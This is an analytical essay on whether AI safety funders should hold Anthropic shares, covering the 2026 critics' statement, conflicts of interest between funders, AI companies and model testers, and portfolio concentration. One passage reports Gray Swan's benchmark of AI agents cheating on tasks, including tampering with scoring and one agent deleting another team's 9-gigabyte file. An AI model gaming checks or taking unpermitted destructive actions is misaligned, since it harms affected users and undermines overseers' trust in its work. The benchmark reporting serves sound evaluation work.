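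Ellen and Tallinn disagree less about the money than they first appear to. Ellen accepts that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists anyway. The investors' endorsement may have mattered more. Researchers who feared AI were more likely to join a company backed by people with the same fear, and Tallinn thinks it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to such investors helped Anthropic recruit early on. If so, the break-even calculation omits an important downside, because a funder's endorsement can help a company even when its money adds nothing to what the company would have raised anyway.

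Anthropic argues that a safety-focused company has to be among the leaders. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Dario Amodei to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy. Amodei says that Anthropic's strategy has always been a "race to the top", in which it raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He argues that responsible practices are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He also lists choices that he says cost the company money, including its support for California's AI safety law SB 53 and strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these choices.

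If Amodei is right, additional capital could have done good, and the funder should want the amount to be large. One test of his view is whether rivals have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index of AI companies' safety efforts, but with only a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI safety index*. Anthropic's example has clearly not raised some rivals' standards very far, though the index can't show whether they would be even lower without it.

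The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that the Center "joined" the coalition, but the statement's contact addresses belong to the Center.

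The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, several people who want AI built as fast as possible, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the institute that ranked Anthropic first. Their signing is compatible with that ranking, since the safest company in a dangerous industry may still be unsafe. Constantin reports that the Center also says Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026 and lobbied to weaken safety bills. In his earlier reply to Calvin, Amodei had defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

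Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. Ten days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who repeated the general defence that Anthropic has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and get AI companies to compete on it, and who added that the company remained true to its vision. These remarks do not address the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges.

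The statement makes it harder to argue that people worried about AI should put new money into Anthropic for the sake of safety, because many of the people whose judgment such an investor might trust now reject the company's approach. It doesn't show that the investors of 2021 chose badly given what they knew.

### Companies that sell tests and safeguards

The case for investing in companies like Apollo Research and Gray Swan, both in Macroscopic's portfolio, differs from the case for investing in a model-maker. They sell tests for dangerous behaviour or defences against misuse, so a funder should want them to grow. It should also want as much of its investment as possible to be money they would not otherwise have raised. An investor who worries that funding a model-maker will speed up AI development hopes that someone else would have provided the money anyway.

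A funder might therefore accept a lower return. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it invests $10 million in a testing company and expects only to get its money back, when an index fund would have doubled it. The funder gives up $10 million in later grants. If the company would not otherwise have raised 60 per cent of the investment, it gains $6 million, and the purchase is worthwhile if each of those dollars does more good than about $1.67 of later grants. That seems fairly easy for a good testing company to achieve at a time when AI is advancing quickly.

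The additional share may also be higher here, because fewer investors specialise in such companies. ImpactAlpha found few funds dedicated to them. One is Mozilla Ventures, which has $35 million and has made about 55 investments in companies working on safe and inclusive AI. Mike Kubzansky, the outgoing head of the Omidyar Network, planned in 2026 to create an investor network with its own fund. It would invest in tools such as algorithm audits and deepfake detection, and press for regulation.

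Kubzansky's plan resembles what Macroscopic does. Both combine investments in safety companies with efforts to influence policy, and the Omidyar Network, like Macroscopic, bought into Anthropic. But a network can bring in investors who would otherwise have put their money elsewhere, and Kubzansky has argued for the idea publicly. A funder can also back safety companies without holding a stake in any model-maker. Geoff Ralston, founder of the Safe AI Fund, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

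Safeguards can also speed up AI development. A bank that would never use an unprotected chatbot may buy one once a security company has made it reliable, which gives the chatbot's developer more money to train its next model. Customers pay for protection against threats to their own business, which are more often data leaks than AIs trying to escape control. Tests can also mislead people who treat a pass as proof of safety. These are reasons to choose such companies carefully, but I think the case for funding them is much stronger than the case for giving new money to a company that trains frontier models.

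## What does owning the shares do to a safety funder's judgment and finances?

Once a foundation owns part of an AI company, its future budget depends on that company's share price. This gives it a financial reason to want the company to do well, even if its mission requires it to fund the company's critics or support laws that would restrict the company. Its grantees also come to depend on the price of a single stock, often without knowing it.

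### How a stake could bend grants

Staff who have watched a stake in an AI company grow several hundredfold may find it easier to believe that the company is responsible, and harder to conclude that buying the shares was a mistake. A foundation is unlikely to refuse to fund a critic for fear of lowering the share price, because one report or campaign rarely moves the price of a company worth around $2 trillion.

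Grantees may also censor themselves. Someone who had talked to Sam Bankman-Fried recalled, in a comment on the 2026 EA Forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, that even after FTX collapsed they "didn't want to insult him lest he one day return" to influence. Bankman-Fried could no longer fund anybody by then.

There is no public evidence that Macroscopic's Anthropic shares have influenced its grants, and little that they haven't. One test would be whether Macroscopic funds groups that want to stop companies like Anthropic from building more powerful models. The EA Forum entry names only four past grantees, none of which mainly campaigns for a pause, but four grantees are weak evidence about a foundation that gives away tens of millions of dollars a year.

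### The argument over Anthropic's money

The question extends well beyond Macroscopic. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put their shares at about $99 billion in October 2026, based on the latest private price. A month later, after the IPO, Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put the pledge itself at $112 billion. As that title suggests, the founders can revoke the pledge. Anthropic also matches donations by its staff, in some cases with three dollars for every dollar given.

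One rough estimate puts total donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at $1.6 billion. Much of the founders' money will probably go to other causes, such as global health, but a twentieth of it would equal more than three years of donations at that rate.

Effective altruists argued during 2026 about what this would do to the field. Critics mainly fear that the money will crowd out advocacy for a pause, even if nobody at Anthropic orders it. They argue that people who got rich by building advanced AI tend to believe researchers can make it safe while companies keep building it, so they will pay for technical research and model testing. Groups that want development to stop will get little, and talented people will go where the jobs are. One critic compared this to drug companies paying for doctors' training, which can come to favour the sponsors' products without anyone lying.

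The same critic predicted that, if the fear is justified, then within five years Anthropic-derived money will supply more than 40 per cent of the funding of AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The critic would consider the fear wrong if most of the money comes from outside the industry and the field's findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

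Others replied that Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree about many things, including Anthropic itself, and that donors who fund what they believe in aren't corrupting anyone. Governments and older foundations fund AI safety too. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of the field's philanthropic money already came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, so new donors might make the field less dependent on one funder's judgment. But Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's Series A, so the old and new money are not fully separate, which weakens this argument.

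A more practical reply is that if Anthropic's shareholders pay for research, the donors who have been funding it can switch to lobbying and advocacy. That would help with the money, but well-paid research jobs would still attract the people a pause campaign would like to hire.

A large stake doesn't always stop its owner from criticizing the company. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article from the day Anthropic went public. The article reported that Moskovitz, a former non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, had repeatedly said on social media that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control. But Moskovitz also has a Facebook fortune, so a foundation with most of its assets in Anthropic would have more to lose.

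### Owning shares in the tester and the tested

Macroscopic has invested in Anthropic and in Apollo Research and Gray Swan, which test AI models, including those of frontier AI companies. If either tester is too lenient when testing Claude, Anthropic's model, Macroscopic could profit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that, to be independent, individuals who check an AI company's safety claims should have no direct financial stake in the company. The audit firm should not depend on any one client for a large part of its revenue, and its pay should not depend on what it finds. Other professions often limit any one client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier AI companies. Even an auditor paid a fixed fee may worry about losing the next contract, or access to the next model,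 if its report is harsh.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets a less demanding standard, under which frontier AI companies should not own, govern or do other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them from inside, or reward those organisations for particular findings. Macroscopic's investments don't break these rules, since Macroscopic is not a frontier AI company.

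An investor that owns shares in an AI company and a small stake in the company testing it can have a strong motive to seek a flattering report, but it usually has less influence over the testers than a paying client does. Suppose a foundation owns $400 million of Anthropic shares and 2 per cent of a testing company worth $100 million. If a flattering report raised Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, the foundation would gain $4 million, twice the value of its stake in the testing company. But a 2 per cent owner can't dismiss the testers or rewrite their report, and the testers would get none of the $4 million, whereas a client can cancel their contract.

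The tie would be stronger if Macroscopic had a seat on the tester's board or owned a large part of it, or if the tester was counting on Macroscopic to invest in its next round. Macroscopic has not said whether any of this is true of Apollo or Gray Swan.

Some evaluators have larger financial ties to Anthropic's employees. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations had no conditions, and Transluce says it accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control. Still, losing a third of its income would affect an organisation much more than a small shareholder's displeasure would.

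Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, thinks the indirect ties matter too. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, which then set up supposedly independent evaluators. Few people would trust a body that checks oil companies if its money came from a charity funded by oil investors. This is a fair point about public trust, which depends on appearances as well as conduct.

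Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. It complains that the standard lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, which closely fits Macroscopic's case. Another complaint concerns Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Goodfire may thus be assessing OpenAI while Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns shares in Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still has it, but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman found nothing public about whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

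### What Gray Swan found about Claude

In December 2026 Gray Swan published test results that bear on whether it favours Anthropic. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares AI models on 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or does something it isn't permitted to do. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using.

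OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Three other OpenAI models also did better than Claude. A tester that crudely favoured Anthropic would probably not have published results that ranked Anthropic's main rival first.

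But the result was not very bad for Anthropic either, since its models and OpenAI's took the first seven places. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, and Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, in 50.9 per cent. Bias is also more likely to come from the choice of scenarios, or the decision about what counts as cheating, than from false scores. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private so that companies can't train their models on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the choice of questions. Comparing Gray Swan's rankings with those of testers that have no link to Anthropic's shareholders, over several years and many models, would be more informative.

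### Ways to reduce the conflict

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Macroscopic could publish what percentage of its assets is in Anthropic and how much of each testing company it owns, as Transluce publishes where its revenue comes from. It could also publish its rules on conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* has sections on investigating grants and on personal investments, and Macroscopic doesn't seem to have published anything similar. Disclosure lets outsiders decide how far to trust a funder's choices, but the funder still has the same reasons to favour the company.

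Recusal, or keeping people with a conflict out of a decision, works best when the conflict is personal. If one grantmaker is married to an Anthropic executive, a colleague can decide on grants to Anthropic's critics. Recusal works less well when the foundation itself owns the shares, because every colleague's future budget depends on them. A foundation can still separate its investment staff from its grant staff, so that the people who choose grants don't know how much of its money depends on the company. That is hard with a team of 14, especially when grants and investments come from one budget.

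Some investors have put their shares into a separate charitable vehicle. Bak-Coleman expects defenders of the evaluators to mention this, and links to a Forbes article about a couple giving away a Facebook fortune, apparently Moskovitz and Tuna. After such a transfer, the investor no longer profits personally but still has a motive to want the shares to rise, because that means more money for causes the investor cares about. Macroscopic is already a nonprofit, so moving its shares to another charity that funds the same causes would change almost nothing.

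A vehicle would help more if outside trustees ran it and sold the shares on a fixed schedule, or if they chose which evaluators to fund. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments. A foundation with AI shares could contribute to such a fund and let the fund's managers choose the evaluators.

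The most thorough remedy is to sell the shares and buy something unrelated to AI. Even then, a foundation that expects to work alongside Anthropic's wealthy donors would have some reason to want the company to do well.

### Too much in one company

There is also a financial case for selling. FTX's bankruptcy, which cut Macroscopic off from a fifth of its assets, had already shown the danger of relying on one company.

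If a foundation has $100 million in a single stock that is equally likely to double or halve, it will end up with either $200 million or $50 million, an average of $125 million. If it splits the money equally between two such stocks that move independently, the average is the same, but there is a one-in-four chance that both double ($200 million), a one-in-four chance that both halve ($50 million), and an even chance that one doubles and the other halves ($125 million).

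The split is better if money has diminishing returns. A common assumption is that value is logarithmic, so every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, whether from $50 million to $100 million or from $100 million to $200 million. The single stock is then worth the same as a guaranteed $100 million, because the possible doubling and the possible halving cancel out. The split is worth the same as a guaranteed $112 million, so splitting alone gains the foundation the equivalent of $12 million.

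The budget that matters for a small foundation may be the combined budget of everyone who funds the same work. If Anthropic does well, its founders, staff and early investors will all have more to give, and the best projects will probably find money without Macroscopic. If Anthropic does badly, they will all have less, and extra money from Macroscopic could keep a good project from closing.

Suppose like-minded funders have a total of $10 billion, all in Anthropic shares, and the shares again either double or halve, leaving $20 billion or $5 billion. With logarithmic value, a dollar does four times as much good when the total is $5 billion as when it is $20 billion. The table therefore counts the good done by a dollar as one unit if Anthropic doubles and four if it halves.

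| Where a small funder keeps one more dollar | Good done if Anthropic doubles | Good done if Anthropic halves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cash | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| An unrelated stock with the same odds | 1.25 | 5 | 3.1 |

Cash that earns nothing is worth more than a stock with an expected return of 25 per cent, because the cash is still available when other funders are short of money. The effect is smaller for causes that few other Anthropic shareholders support. Some of Macroscopic's causes may be in that group, such as keeping malevolent people out of power, and for those its own portfolio matters more than other funders' portfolios.

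This was one of two reasons for selling in an argument that circulated among AI safety donors in 2026. The other was that different investments could earn more than Anthropic, mostly through leverage (investing borrowed money). The argument's author thought better returns were about five times as important as the overexposure, though some collaborators disputed the claim about returns.

Leverage is a serious risk, since a foundation that borrows $100 million to add to its own $100 million loses everything if its investments fall by half. Critics pointed out that a leveraged bet can fail even when the investor is only slightly wrong about how AI will develop, and that funds with very high past returns may not be able to repeat them with tens of billions of dollars. Some also thought that certain AI investment funds would speed up AI more than keeping Anthropic shares does, and that any large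 bet on AI tempts its owner to play down the risks. Another commenter guessed that Anthropic's shares were three to five times as risky as a broad index fund, which would be a reason to sell them whether or not the foundation borrows. The argument for selling to reduce overexposure looks sounder than the argument for selling to earn higher returns, since it doesn't require donors to be good at picking investments.

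Selling shares can lower their price. The author used an AI model to make a quick estimate that selling a tenth of all Anthropic's shares evenly over the six months after the IPO would lower the price by about 8 per cent, but called the figure unstable. A drop that large would matter to the founders, whose sales might also frighten other investors. If the effect is proportional, a foundation that sold 0.1 per cent of the company would lower the price by about 0.08 per cent. Once any restrictions on resale have ended, Macroscopic could probably sell its whole stake without anyone noticing.

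Mission hedging is a reason to hold the shares, because it favours assets that rise when AI moves fast. But in the example above, Anthropic shares match the unrelated stock only if grants do four times as much good in the world where Anthropic doubles as they would with the same total budget in the world where it halves, which is a demanding condition.

Anthropic shares are also an imperfect hedge against rapid AI progress. They could collapse because OpenAI or Google overtook Anthropic, and the funder would then lose much of its money while AI advanced as fast as ever. A funder that wants this hedge could spread its money across several AI companies and chipmakers. That would also make it less dependent on Anthropic, but it would give the funder a reason to be lenient toward the whole industry.
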